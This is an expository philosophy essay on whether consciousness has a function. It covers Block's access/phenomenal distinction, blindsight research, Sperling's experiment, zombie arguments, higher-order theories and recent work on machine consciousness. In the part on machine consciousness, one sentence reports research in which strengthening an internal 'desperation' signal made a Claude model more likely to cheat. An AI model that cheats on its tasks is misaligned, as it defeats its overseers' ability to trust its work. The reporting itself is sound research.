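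Much of this depends on the picture of the ocean, which few physicalists or dualists will accept. Bekkers and Ciaunica also make a prediction that they say could prove them wrong. If surgeons gradually replaced someone's neurons with chips, they expect the person's thoughts to feel more and more mechanical until experience disappeared, while the person's behaviour stayed the same. As partial support, they mention that people with artificial limbs often find them unnatural at first. But the chips would send the same signals as the neurons they replaced, whereas an artificial limb does not send the brain the signals that the old limb did. A more serious problem is that their test would count against them even if their prediction were right. They say that they would be wrong if the person reported no change, but speech is part of behaviour, so a person whose behaviour stayed the same would report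 no change.

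## Access consciousness, phenomenal consciousness and which one does the work

One way to find out what something does is to take it away and see what goes wrong. Nobody can remove a person's experience and leave the rest of the brain alone, but some injuries seem to come close. People with blindsight have lost all or part of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet when researchers press them to guess what is there, they are often right.

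The psychologist Anthony Marcel remarked that a thirsty blindsight patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of their visual field. Marcel and several others concluded that consciousness enables people to use information from their senses in reasoning, speech and deliberate action. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) argues that the example supports this conclusion about access consciousness but not about phenomenal consciousness. Block also admits that the example is idealised, since real patients probably can't make out a glass on the blind side.

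### What blindsight patients can do

The most studied patient, known as GY, lost nearly all the primary visual cortex in the left half of his brain after a traffic accident at the age of eight, and with it his sight to the right. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) describes several experiments with him. In one, from 1997, a black disc flashed on his blind side during one of two 600-millisecond intervals, and he had to say which. He did this well even when he reported no awareness of the disc. When judging the direction of motion, he was right nearly every time in some conditions.

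In a later experiment, a striped square appeared either high or low on one side, and GY had to choose the place where it had *not* appeared. As the stripes became clearer, he got better at this on his good side but worse on his blind side. With the clearest stripes on his blind side, he wrongly chose the square's location 62% of the time, almost as often as he chose it when told to (64%). He seemed to have the information without being able to use it as he wished, much like the thirsty patient.

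### Where the argument goes wrong

The reasoning about the glass of water runs roughly as follows:

1. The patient is not conscious of the glass.
2. The patient's brain has information about the glass, but the patient doesn't use it to reason or act.
3. So consciousness is what enables people to use such information.

If "conscious" means access conscious throughout, the conclusion is true but obvious, since information that never reaches the systems that control reasoning and action cannot guide them. If "conscious" means having an experience, the conclusion is interesting but doesn't follow, because the missing access already explains why the patient doesn't reach. Block thinks that people find the argument convincing because they switch between the two meanings, and so credit experience with what access does.

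Block finds the same confusion of access with phenomenal consciousness in many other places. The psychologist Bernard Baars listed eighteen functions of consciousness, on the grounds that people lose them when they lose consciousness. Baars says he is explaining experience, but his global workspace theory is about how the brain makes information widely available, which is access consciousness.

Searle relied on the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's descriptions of epileptic patients who kept walking, driving or playing the piano during a seizure, but only mechanically. He took them to be totally unconscious and inferred that consciousness makes behaviour flexible and creative. But one of these patients threaded his way through traffic or a crowd, and it is hard to believe that he saw nothing. Penfield mostly describes patients who can't plan or make decisions, which is a failure of access. Block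 also notes that Searle says elsewhere that a totally unconscious driver would crash, although the epileptic driver got home.

Removing something can mislead us about its function even when we know exactly what we removed. Block borrows a story about Martians who want to know what a drinking fountain in the Pentagon is for. They vaporise it, the pipes burst noisily and everyone comes out to look, so the Martians conclude that the fountain's function was to keep people in their offices.

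None of this implies that experience has no effects. Perhaps the patient lacks access to the glass *because* he has no experience of it. Block calls this a bold hypothesis rather than a fallacy. Atkinson and Davies (1995), in *Consciousness without conflation*, think that some of the people Block criticises were relying on something like it, since common sense already treats experience as what makes information available to us. That is a reasonable defence of their logic, but it means that common sense supports the conclusion and the patient adds little evidence, since he would behave the same way if experience depended on access instead.

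### The superblindsighter

Better evidence would come from someone who had access without experience. Block imagines a "superblindsighter", a patient who has learned to guess without any prompting. The knowledge that there is an X on his blind side pops into his head, as some people just know what time it is. He can reason from this knowledge and act on it. But he says that having it is nothing like seeing an X on his good side, and Block asks us to take his word. His thought about the X may be an experience, even if the state of his visual system that produced it is not.

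A functionalist might object that the superblindsighter still has much poorer access than a sighted person, and that he would have visual experience if his access were as good as ours. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Block replies that ordinary vision sometimes involves poor access too. If you wave a coloured object near your ear, you can see that something is moving but can hardly tell its shape or colour, yet you experience the movement.

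This shows that poor access can come with experience, so poor access alone can't be why the superblindsighter has none. But the superblindsight case doesn't isolate experience completely, because the superblindsighter can report that he isn't seeing the X, while a sighted person would report seeing it. For their access to match in every respect, he would have to say that he sees it too, and then nobody could tell that he was unusual.

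Block followed up several reports of patients who seemed a little like superblindsighters, and none of the reports held up. He takes this seriously as a sign that experience and access are closely connected. If such a patient were found and reached for a glass of water as readily as anyone else, that would be good evidence that people can do so without visual experience of the glass.

### Whether blindsight patients see something after all

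The discussion so far has relied on blindsight patients' reports that they see nothing on the blind side. Phillips thinks that they do have visual experience there, but that it is so weak and strange that they don't describe it as seeing.

Phillips relies on signal detection theory, which separates how strongly a stimulus affects someone from how strong the effect must be before they report seeing it. Suppose that an empty screen produces a signal of about 2 in a patient's visual system and a faint flash produces about 4, with some variation. A cautious patient who says "yes" only when the signal exceeds 7 will nearly always deny seeing the flash. But if we ask which of two intervals contained the flash, the patient will usually be right by picking the one with the stronger signal, so we don't need unconscious perception to explain both results.

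There is good evidence that GY is cautious in this way. Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, found that he used a different threshold when answering yes or no than when choosing between intervals. Phillips puts GY's bias at about 2 for yes-or-no questions and about 0 for choices, on the usual scale where zero means no bias. For moving targets, this difference accounted for the whole gap between GY's denials and his correct choices. The same caution could explain the experiment with the stripes. If GY always picked the place with the stronger signal unless he was sure he had seen something, he would keep choosing the wrong place.

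Michel and Lau reply in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* with an experiment in which researchers showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side, so that he did equally well on both sides. He still reported awareness 43% of the time on the good side and only 3% on the blind side. Phillips answers that equal scores don't require similar experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell from a traffic light's position that it means "stop", and GY may likewise rely on something he wouldn't call seeing. When researchers asked GY whether he was "aware" of a light instead of whether he "saw" it, he said yes almost everywhere on his blind side.

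Michel and Lau doubt that this kind of awareness explains GY's performance. He might notice that something had happened, perhaps by feeling his eyes move, without experiencing the features he then guessed correctly. They also point out that GY was as willing to bet on his answers for the blind side as for the good side, so he wasn't being cautious in general. But his high bets matched his correct answers less well on the blind side. He knew he was doing well overall but was bad at telling which answers were right. This is a problem for Phillips, because someone guided by a faint experience might be expected to notice when it was a little clearer, especially after years of practice.

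GY's results with stationary targets are also disputed. He was better at choosing the interval that contained a target than his yes-or-no answers would predict, even allowing for his strict threshold for saying yes. Phillips adopts a suggestion from Azzopardi and Cowey that this threshold kept shifting, which would make GY's yes-or-no performance look worse than it should. Michel and Lau accept that the threshold may have shifted, but suggest that this was because GY had no conscious experience of stationary targets to help him keep it steady.

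Vision on the blind side is not always worse. Trevethan et al. (2006) found that another patient, DB, could detect a pattern with 8% contrast on his blind side but needed 12% on his good side. Phillips can accept this, because he claims only that blind-side vision is different and generally poorer, and brain damage need not harm every ability equally.

The two sides disagree most deeply about whether a weak signal produces experience. Michel and Lau point out that the neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, and we don't have faint experiences of elephants as a result. A signal might therefore have to reach a certain strength before it produces any experience, whatever the person decides to report. If GY's signals fall below that level, he is guessing without experience. Phillips argues in *Better methods wont achieve consensus* that better experiments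 alone can't resolve this, because researchers first have to agree on how thresholds and sensitivity relate to consciousness.

Block's criticism of the original argument holds whether or not Phillips is right that the patients have experience on the blind side. If they don't, they lack both experience and access, and we can't tell which loss explains their behaviour. If they do, what they lack is good access, so their failure to reach for the water is no evidence of what experience does.

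### Experience without access

Block also proposes a case of experience without access. Suppose you are deep in conversation and realise at noon that someone has been drilling in the street for some time. Block thinks you heard the drill all along, but the information became available for you to talk about or act on only at noon.

In an experiment published in 1960, George Sperling flashed groups of letters, for example three rows of three, for about 50 milliseconds. People typically said they had seen all or most of the letters, but could name only about half. He then tried playing a high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared, to indicate whether people should name the top, middle or bottom row. They could usually name the whole row, whichever it was, but hardly any other letters. They didn't know in advance which row they would need, so their brains must have briefly held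 information about nearly all nine letters, although they could report only four or five.

According to Block, people in this experiment experience all the letters at once, as specific letters or at least specific shapes, but have access to only a few. Philosophers describe this as experience "overflowing" access. Block relies on his own and others' reports of what the experiment is like, but he would not treat introspection as conclusive.

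The scores fit other explanations too. Perhaps the brain stores all nine letters unconsciously, and the tone determines which ones people then experience. Or perhaps people experience a few specific letters and a vague impression of letter-like shapes elsewhere. They might still believe they saw every letter clearly, because any letter they attend to becomes clear, just as a child might think the fridge light is always on because it is on whenever the door is open.

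Whether people experienced letters without access to them also depends on what counts as access. If access means availability, people had access to each letter, because they could have reported any one of them. Block replied in 1995 that they did not have access to all the letters together. He later redefined access to require that information actually be broadcast in the brain, not just available, which makes it easier to say that people experienced most of the letters without access.

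Block mentions a case from the Second World War. Two American dentists put patients under general anaesthetic, numbed one side of the mouth, and drilled or pulled teeth on both sides. When the dentists later stimulated the lining of the nose, patients felt dental pain only on the side that had not been numbed. They may have been in pain during the operation without being able to report it or do anything about it. Or they may have felt nothing at the time, and the dental work left the kind of trace that pain would have left.

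### Whether anyone could study it

Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett think that experience without access is not a scientific hypothesis. They imagine surgeons who disconnect the part of a patient's brain that processes colour, while leaving it to respond to colours exactly as before. The patient says that he no longer sees any colour. A scientist who believes in experience without access might insist that the patient still experiences red but can't tell anyone, or even himself. Cohen and Dennett object that nothing could confirm or refute this, because the scientist is ignoring the patient's own report, which is the usual evidence about what he experiences.

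This objection is strong against experience that affects nothing. But as *The methodological puzzle* points out, experience could lack access and still have other effects. Cohen and Dennett themselves count emotional reactions among the functions that could give evidence of consciousness, and these are distinct from the reasoning and reporting that make up access. A frightening picture might still upset a patient who couldn't report it. Sperling's subjects are even less like the imagined patient, because they could have named any of the letters if the tone had been different.

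The objection also gives no reason to think that experience does nothing. If Dennett is right that experience consists of its effects, it is a mistake to ask what experience adds to those effects, and the patient's lack of access is his lack of experience.

### Three ways the brain might be arranged

Block describes three ways the system responsible for experience could relate to the system that controls reasoning and deliberate action. In the first, which he adapts from a model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter, information from the senses has to pass through the experience system before it reaches the control system. In the second, the two are a single system. In the third, the control system comes first, and experience is a by-product that has no effect on what people do.

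Blindsight fits all of these arrangements, because damage early in the visual system would keep information from reaching either experience or control, whichever came first. So showing that people perform better when they are conscious of something does not yet show that experience helps them. It does not favor the by-product view either, since the other arrangements predict the same result.

Other evidence might separate them. Sometimes the solution to a hard problem suddenly occurs to us, although we were not aware of working on it. If the control system did that work, some of what it does involves no experience, which counts against treating the two as the same thing. And if people in Sperling's experiment experience letters that never reach the control system, experience can't simply be a by-product of what that system does. Experience might even store the letters until the tone sounds,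 which would help to explain how people can name them.

The psychologist Martha Farah objected to Schacter's model on the grounds that blindsight is always worse than normal sight. If experience were a separate stage, Farah reasoned, information should sometimes be able to bypass it without any loss. Block replied that this assumes experience does no processing of its own. Experience might instead be like the fluid in his hydraulic computer, which would stop if someone drained the fluid.

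## Whether any intelligent activity could run without experience

Blindsight suggests that people may be able to do some things without experience that they usually do with it. Conscious inessentialism is a much more general claim. *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* (Flanagan and Polger, 1995) takes its definition of the claim from a 1992 book by Flanagan. On this definition, any intelligent activity in any cognitive domain "can in principle be done without these conscious accompaniments", even if we do it "with conscious accompaniments". In a 1991 version, Flanagan wrote "mental activity" instead of "intelligent activity". The change makes the claim easier to defend, because having a vivid daydream is a mental activity, and it is hard to see how anyone could have one without experience.

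Conscious inessentialism is a thesis about each intelligent activity taken separately. It could be true of chess and of translation, with a different unconscious machine for each, even if no single unconscious being could do everything a person does. Similarly, a shop might be able to close on any one day of the week but not on all seven. Moody overlooks this when he infers from conscious inessentialism that there could be a whole world of people without experience.

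### Three readings of "in principle"

On the logical reading, the thesis means that we can, without contradiction, describe the activity as going on without experience. On the metaphysical reading, it means that the activity could have gone on without experience, perhaps under other laws of nature. On the nomological reading, it means that this could happen under the actual laws. Flanagan and Polger stress that being possible in any of these senses does not make something likely. In 1995 it was extremely unlikely that the Pope and Mother Teresa would picnic on the moon within the month, but the laws of nature allowed it, since astronauts had already been there.

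Someone who wants to build an intelligent machine needs the nomological reading, because the machine will have to work under the actual laws of nature. Zombies can't support that reading because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people usually assume that they could not exist in our world. Even if they are possible under other laws, that doesn't help an engineer.

Flanagan and Polger think that, as far as anyone knows, the nomological reading is also true. *Conversations with Zombies* mentions two reasons for believing in conscious inessentialism. One is that scientists can only show that certain states regularly go with consciousness, so the connection is contingent. This supports only the weaker readings, since a contingent connection can still be a law of nature, as the law of gravity is. The other is that psychologists keep finding that much of recognising people, solving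 problems and using language happens outside consciousness. That evidence does concern the actual laws, but it comes from conscious people and covers only parts of what they do.

Better evidence would be a machine that did the whole activity and felt nothing. Pocket calculators do arithmetic, and hardly anyone thinks they have experience. But the more a machine can do, the harder it is to be confident that it feels nothing, and if Block is right about Commander Data, we may have no way of finding out whether it does. The nomological reading is therefore easiest to confirm for simple activities like arithmetic, where it matters least.

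Dennett thinks that experience consists of abilities such as reflecting on one's own states. He would therefore deny that it is even logically possible for an activity that requires those abilities to run without experience.

### Moody's zombie earth

Moody tries to show that at least one activity requires experience, namely coming up with the idea of it. *Conversations with Zombies* uses "zombie" for any being that behaves much as people do but has no experience, whether or not it is a physical duplicate of anyone. The discussion of Moody's argument here follows that looser use. The argument runs roughly as follows:

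1. A zombie who grew up among us could learn to talk about dreams and consciousness as fluently as we do.
2. Now imagine an isolated world of zombies who have never met anyone with experience. Their mathematics and natural science could be much like ours.
3. Their words for mental states would refer only to what people do or can do. "Understanding Chinese" would mean being able to respond well in Chinese.
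4. Nothing in their lives would prompt them to wonder whether two people who behave alike might see colours differently.
5. So their philosophy and fiction would lack such ideas, and we could not explain the ideas to them if we visited.
6. So a community needs consciousness to originate these ideas, though not to repeat them, and conscious inessentialism is false "at the level of culture".

One of Moody's examples comes from the *Terminator* films, which sometimes show the world as a robot sees it, with readouts along the bottom of the screen. Human viewers understand this because they can imagine inwardly looking at the readouts and the world together. Moody thinks zombies couldn't make sense of it. He also thinks they might have a word for dreams, if they sometimes woke with apparent memories that didn't fit their other memories. But they would be baffled by human philosophers who insist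 that dreams are experiences people have while asleep.

Flanagan and Polger reply first that conscious inessentialism implies nothing about whether we could tell who is conscious. That is true, but it doesn't answer Moody. Inventing a concept is an intelligent activity, so if it required consciousness, the thesis would be false even if nobody could tell who was conscious.

Their better reply describes how zombies might come to have words like "seeing" and "dreams". Suppose zombies can detect trees but sometimes bump into them. Other zombies notice and start shouting a warning, which makes a zombie turn until its light-sensitive cells face the tree. They come to call having those cells pointed the right way "seeing". Suppose also that zombies recharge at night, and their speech centres sometimes stay active while they do. In the morning they report the resulting stories and call these reports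 "dreams". The reports might be useful, because they could show how well the recharging had gone.

Zombies might also have a version of the puzzle about colours. They could wonder whether somebody had two sets of crossed wires, so that grass put him into the state that makes other zombies say "red", but he said "green" anyway. Flanagan and Polger think nobody could distinguish this from the human puzzle.

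The stories about seeing and dreaming are convincing because the zombies' words refer to things that other zombies can observe or could find by looking inside a head. The puzzle about colours is harder to explain. A zombie surgeon could find the crossed wires, but people also wonder whether colours might look different to two people with identically wired brains. Flanagan and Polger don't explain how anyone without experience would come to wonder about that.

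Moody may therefore be right that isolated zombies would probably never think of the idea. But the conclusion requires that they could not, so Flanagan and Polger need only one possible history in which zombies do. The zombies should work the idea out in that history, since arriving at it by chance would not be intelligent activity.

Dennett accuses both sides of this exchange of careless imagining, since zombies who behave exactly as we do would write just as many books about inverted colours. This is a fair criticism of Moody, who starts with beings whose behaviour nobody could tell from ours, which means they can't lack our philosophy, but later describes beings whose behaviour is only "very similar". Those beings could lack it without contradiction, and we can sensibly ask what they would go on to invent. Dennett's point doesn't settle that question, because stipulating that a world contains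 books about inverted colours doesn't explain how anyone there came to write them.

In *Todd Moody's Zombies*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1995) argues that zombies would need a "pseudo-consciousness" to behave like humans, and that it would have all the observable qualities of human consciousness. Such zombies would presumably have to keep track of their own states, so they would have a use for words to describe those states.

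*The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) proposes a test that resembles Moody's argument. According to the paper, if a system has received no outside information about consciousness, yet describes as many of its key features as people can, we should be as confident that the system is conscious as we are that other people are. A language model that learned from human writing could not take this test. The test also depends on the claim that beings without experience would not describe it unprompted, which McCarthy's suggestion gives us reason to doubt.

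### Dispensable is not the same as idle

Even if conscious inessentialism were true on every reading, experience might still have effects in us. Flanagan and Polger themselves say that experience could be inessential to intelligent life in general but essential to ours, and they suspect that it helps human beings learn.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that consciousness has no function. He challenged anyone who disagreed to name an advantage of doing something consciously and explain how we would lose that advantage if the same mechanism did the same thing unconsciously. For example, a hand would be just as safe if the same nerve signals pulled it away and nothing hurt, even though pain seems useful for avoiding injury.

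Akagi (2019), in *Phenomenality, conscious states, and consciousness inessentialism*, answers by applying the same reasoning to hearts. A mammal's heart can't pump blood without beating, but other pumps have no beat, such as the Archimedes' screw, which lifts water with a steadily turning spiral. If Harnad's reasoning were sound, the heart's rhythm would have no function either, because a pump without a rhythm could do the job.

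Harnad could reply that he asked about the same mechanism, not a different one. This reply assumes that the mechanism could stay the same while the experience disappeared. If experience is part of how the mechanism works in us, as beating is part of how a heart pumps, removing the experience would change the mechanism.

None of this proves that experience has a function. Akagi borrows another example from Block, in which a computer's red wires would carry signals equally well if their insulation were blue. Akagi concludes that, for all we know, experience might be like the colour of the wires rather than the rhythm of the heart.

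Whether experience has effects is also a separate question from whether it evolved because of them. Polger and Flanagan (2002), in *Consciousness, adaptation and epiphenomenalism*, consider the possibility that dreams are not adaptations. Even if they are not, dreams might have effects, just as the sound of a heartbeat helps doctors diagnose patients although hearts did not evolve to make that sound.

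### Conscious states and what makes them conscious

Akagi thinks researchers often miss the real question because "phenomenal consciousness" is ambiguous. It can refer to conscious states, such as pains, or to phenomenality, the property of there being something it is like to be in them. Similarly, a ball can roll, but its roundness can't. A wheel works because it is round, but a round plate would hold food just as well if it were square. Likewise, a conscious state may have effects that do not depend on its being conscious.

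The psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson proposed that consciousness allows an animal's bodily needs to guide its actions. In one experiment, animals ate food pellets along with a chemical that made them ill, and later avoided the pellets. Animals that also received an anti-sickness drug were less likely to avoid them. Feeling sick was plausibly involved, but the drug blocks serotonin receptors, so it changed the animals' brain chemistry as well as how they felt. The experiment can't show which change mattered.

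The psychologist Jeffrey Gray was aware of this problem and suggested that experience works like a display, on which the brain can compare information from different senses and notice errors. He compared it to a sketch of St Mark's Square, which can help an artist remember the place even though all the machinery of memory is in the artist's brain. Akagi objects that the display seems to work by storing and comparing information, and that Gray never explains what consciousness adds.

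Perhaps no experiment could meet this demanding standard, since nobody can change how a state feels without changing something else about it. A physicalist can also question whether the feeling makes a separate contribution at all. If the feeling of nausea is a physical property of the brain, then finding out what that property does is finding out what the feeling does.

### An experiment with agents that had no human language

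In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) took Moody's isolated world as the starting point for an experiment. When a language model writes "I", it may only be reproducing a pattern in human text. They therefore trained small neural networks, or agents, without human text and gave them no symbol for themselves, to see what signals would develop.

Two agents play a game in episodes of ten steps. Each agent receives one of three private states at the first step only and has to retain it. At every step, each agent takes two actions. The correct choice for one depends on its own state and for the other on its partner's, and the agents share a reward for correct actions. Each agent can also send one of seven tokens at each step. One token stands for silence, and the other six have no meaning until the agents develop a code.

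The agents were right about their partner's state 91% of the time with messages and 33% of the time without them, which is no better than guessing. The messages were almost all about the sender's own state. Each of the ten pairs developed a different code, and on average, messages from another pair's agent didn't help.

Wu and Xiao expected this, because the game rewards agents for sharing their states. They were more interested in the effect of also giving each agent an echo, a copy of its own last message. They replaced a quarter of the echoes with random tokens and added a small penalty for breaking silence. After a false echo, an agent was on average 12 percentage points more likely to send a message at the next step, while its partner's behaviour did not change. The effect appeared in all ten pairs, though in two of them the agents still rarely sent messages.

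To test whether the agents had just learned to use an extra input, Wu and Xiao trained more agents with other kinds of feedback, then altered individual tokens in what an agent received. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, in the probability that the agent would speak at the next step.

| Feedback during training | After a change to the agent's own token | After a change to its partner's token |
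|---|---|---|
| Echo of its own last message | +23.1 | −0.1 |
| No echo | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Its own message from a different episode | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Both agents' last messages, unlabelled and in random order | +23.5 | +7.0 |

All four groups communicated about equally well, so an extra input was not enough to produce the response. The feedback had to be about the agent's current message, and the agents could learn which message was their own without a label.

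In another test, the researchers changed the token an agent transmitted, so the echo accurately reported a message the agent had not selected. The agent reacted as strongly as it did to a false echo, which suggests that it was comparing the echo with its original selection. Speaking again raised the partner's accuracy by about 8 percentage points compared with a token from another episode. The agent's reaction to a mismatch shrank quickly over the first few steps of an episode, as the partner became sure of the sender's state and a correction became less useful. When an agent's state changed partway through an episode, it sent the signal for the new state instead of repeating the old one.

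Wu and Xiao suspend judgment about whether their agents have experience, because an agent could have a signal for "I am seeing blue" even if blue looked like nothing to it. They study structures that some theories of consciousness require, such as a system's representation of its own states, and say that their agents don't fully satisfy any of those theories.

If we assume that networks this small have no experience, the results slightly favour Flanagan and Polger. Signals about oneself can arise without experience, simply because they help two agents coordinate. Moody's main claim remains untested, since the game doesn't reward an agent for wondering whether colours look different to its partner, and seven tokens allow little philosophical discussion.

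### Whether machines would need experience, or get it anyway

Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, argue that evolved animals need experiential awareness to reason, but that machines do not. The earliest animals with brains only reacted to what they sensed. Much later, mammals began to plan by simulating possible futures, using the same circuits for imagined scenes as for real ones. An animal that imagined a predator could therefore trigger its own fight-or-flight response. To plan safely, it needed something like a switch to stop its reflexes from responding to imagined events, and so it had to distinguish what was happening now from what it was remembering or imagining. Because engineers can build machines without these reflexes, Sritriratanarak and Garcia conclude that we can build "zombie artificial systems of arbitrary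 intelligence".

This is a claim about what people can build, so the nomological reading applies. But Sritriratanarak and Garcia define experiential awareness as the ability to identify a "here and now" and to place oneself in it, and they take no position on whether this awareness is phenomenal. A machine might have either this ability or experience without the other.

A machine probably couldn't plan without this ability either. A robot that mistook predicted obstacles for real ones would keep braking for things that weren't there, even if it had no reflexes. The paper's own model of planning already comes close to meeting the definition, because the system keeps its description of the present world, with itself in it, separate from its descriptions of possible futures.

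*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) argues that consciousness and intelligence are independent in principle but may go together in practice. A generally intelligent system has to cope with new situations, which is easier if it can model the world and itself, notice when its approach is failing and try something else. Several theories of consciousness treat these same abilities as signs of experience, so engineers who aim only for general intelligence might also produce conscious systems.

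Chandaria and colleagues cite research on how language models work internally as evidence. Urbina-Rodriguez and others found that training produces a core of components that carry information jointly, much as certain areas of the human brain do, and that disabling this core harms performance unusually badly. In people, this joint processing breaks down under anaesthesia. Sofroniew and others found internal signals for emotions in one of Anthropic's Claude models, and strengthening the signal for desperation made the model more likely to cheat. But they identified these signals by asking the model for stories about emotional characters, so the signals may reflect how people write about emotions.

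Chandaria and colleagues call consciousness and intelligence independent in the logical sense, meaning that neither concept implies the other. They also suggest that the two go together in the systems people are likely to build. Both claims could be true, and so could the nomological reading of conscious inessentialism. Refuting that reading would require showing that every system the laws of nature allow to do these things has experience, including systems far too large for anyone to build. For someone deciding what to build, it is more useful to ask whether any practical design would do the job without experience. The answer could be yes for a machine that only plays chess or only translates, and no for one that can handle whatever situation arises.

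Chandaria and colleagues also explain why the overlap may be misleading. Scientists identified the signs of consciousness mainly by studying humans and other mammals, which are intelligent as well as conscious, so some of the signs may instead be signs of intelligence. There are good independent reasons to think that a system needs to monitor itself to handle unfamiliar problems, but they do not show that a self-monitoring system feels anything.

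## Higher-order theories and what a state gains by being conscious

People can want something without noticing that they want it. A woman absorbed in a phone call may fill a glass with water before she realises that she is thirsty. On a higher-order theory, her desire became conscious when she represented herself as having it. The desire is a first-order state because it is about water, while the state that makes it conscious is a higher-order state because it is about the desire. Similarly, seeing a red light can make a driver brake, and the perception becomes conscious if the driver is also aware of seeing red.

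In *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Rosenthal (2026) starts from what he regards as the common-sense view that nobody would call a mental state conscious if the person in it were unaware of being in it. Philosophers disagree about what this awareness is. David Armstrong thought it was a kind of inner perception. Rosenthal thinks it is a thought, such as "I am seeing red", and Peter Carruthers has argued that a disposition to have the thought is enough.

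In Rosenthal's version the higher-order thought is usually unconscious. It would become conscious only if the person had a further thought about it, which is rare, so the theory doesn't require an endless series of thoughts. The awareness must also seem direct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes a patient who works out during a session with a psychiatrist that he wants to kill his boss. He knows about the desire, but it may still not feel like a conscious one.

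Block distinguishes ambitious higher-order theories from modest ones. On an ambitious theory, there is something it is like to be in a state because of higher-order representation. On a modest theory, such representation explains only our ability to monitor our own minds. If an ambitious theory is true, zombies are impossible, because a physical duplicate of a person would have the same higher-order states. Defenders of zombies can answer this as they answer functionalism.

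### What is left for consciousness to do

"Conscious" has at least three uses here. A mouse is conscious when it is awake, and it is conscious *of* a cat when it perceives the cat. Both help keep it alive, since perceiving the cat makes it stay in its hole. The third use applies to mental states. On higher-order theories, the mouse's perception of the cat is a conscious state only if the mouse also represents itself as seeing a cat. But the perception could keep the mouse in its hole without that further representation.

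Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, argues that states gain little or nothing useful by being conscious. He limits the argument to thoughts, desires and intentions, not perceptions. Suppose a woman goes to the kitchen because she wants water and believes there is a tap there. The content of these states explains both what they cause and why her action is rational. They have the same content when unconscious, so the extra thought "I want water" that makes her desire conscious should make little difference to where she walks.

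This is a reason to expect the extra thought to contribute little, but it doesn't show that the thought contributes nothing. So Rosenthal goes through the main proposals about what it might contribute.

### Whether conscious thinking is better thinking

Armstrong held that we have to be aware of our thoughts to know what to think next. Shoemaker argued that rational people revise their beliefs and desires, and need beliefs about those states to do so. Rosenthal replied that we often reach solutions without conscious work, and that rehearsing each step consciously tends to be slow and awkward.

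He also relies on an experiment by Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues, in *On Making the Right Choice*. Participants read about four imaginary cars, each with either 4 or 12 attributes. The best car had 75% good attributes, two had 50% and the worst had 25%. Some participants then spent four minutes thinking about the cars, while others spent the time solving anagrams, knowing that they would have to choose a car afterwards. With 4 attributes, those who had thought about the cars usually picked the best one. With 12 they did badly, whereas the distracted participants did about equally well in both cases.

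Each condition had only 18 to 22 people, and the result has not held up. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2023), in *On making the right choice*, had 399 students make one choice after deliberating and another after a three-minute word puzzle. They used the conditions that supporters of the effect had recommended, but found no advantage for distraction. They also reviewed earlier experiments and found positive results only in small ones.

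Rosenthal claims only that conscious thinking adds little, so distracted people don't have to choose better than those who deliberate for him to be right. But even if both groups chose equally well, this would be weak evidence for his claim, because people may have formed their preferences while reading about the cars. The experiments also manipulated attention rather than higher-order thoughts. The people doing anagrams could have had occasional conscious thoughts about the cars, and the people who deliberated had more first-order thoughts about them as well as more awareness of those thoughts.

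Rosenthal also draws on older work by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people sometimes sincerely report beliefs and desires that would explain their behaviour but that they didn't have. If the thoughts we are aware of can differ from the ones that guided a choice, awareness can't be what made the choice rational. This is better evidence for Rosenthal's view, though it covers only cases where people are wrong about themselves.

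Arithmetic seems to be an exception, since hardly anyone can do a long sum without thinking about it consciously. Rosenthal's explanation is that we learn the rules in words and apply them best in words. Putting a thought into words also makes it conscious, because anyone who can say "it's raining" could as easily say "I think it's raining". So using words may explain both why we do the sum well and why we think about it consciously.

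The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls proposed that we need higher-order thoughts to find the faulty step in a long chain of reasoning. Rosenthal answers that a faulty step will usually conflict with something else the person believes, and that this conflict is enough to reveal it. He argues similarly about executive function, the adjustment of plans and behaviour to circumstances. When desires compete, the one with stronger links to the person's other states can prevail. Even if some part of the brain registers the conflict, it need not represent the person as *having* those desires.

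### Decisions and the exclusion task

Benjamin Libet asked people to make a simple movement, such as moving a finger, and report when they decided to move. The brain activity that started the movement began well before the reported decision. Many people have taken this as a threat to free will, but Rosenthal thinks the early activity may be the decision itself, which causes the movement first and becomes conscious later. Libet thought that people could still consciously cancel the movement. Rosenthal points out that the decision to cancel might also take effect before it becomes conscious, and that Libet had no evidence against this.

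An experiment by the psychologist Larry Jacoby is harder for Rosenthal to explain. People saw a word such as "reason" and then had to complete "rea–" with any *other* word. They mostly managed this if they had seen the first word consciously. If it had appeared too briefly or behind a mask, they tended to write the word they were supposed to avoid. Rosenthal says this doesn't show that intentions have to be conscious, because people who don't know they saw "reason" don't think they are breaking the rule.

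That is right about intentions, but on Rosenthal's own account, the conscious group succeeded because their intention to follow the instructions interacted with higher-order thoughts that they had seen the word. These thoughts were therefore useful, at least in a task whose instructions concern what one has seen.

### How thoughts might become conscious without a benefit

If being conscious does so little for a thought, we need another explanation for why so many thoughts are conscious. Rosenthal suggests that thoughts began to be conscious through people's attempts to explain what others said and did. People supposed that inner states caused speech, and told these states apart by the meanings of the words each state produced. This gave them the idea of a thought. They then applied the idea to themselves, at first by observing their own behaviour much as they observed other people's.

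With practice the inference became automatic. Eventually, just being inclined to say "it's raining" was enough to prompt the thought "I think it's raining", without any sense of having inferred it. At that point thoughts became conscious. Explaining people's behaviour is very useful in social life, but Rosenthal thinks people already had that benefit when they still had to observe themselves. He concludes that animals without language probably have no conscious thoughts, although many have conscious perceptions, which he explains differently.

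Rosenthal accepts that the automatic version may be faster and happen more often, but denies that this gives it a further function. That denial seems hasty, because in a conversation, someone who immediately knows what they think has an advantage over someone who has to watch themselves to find out.

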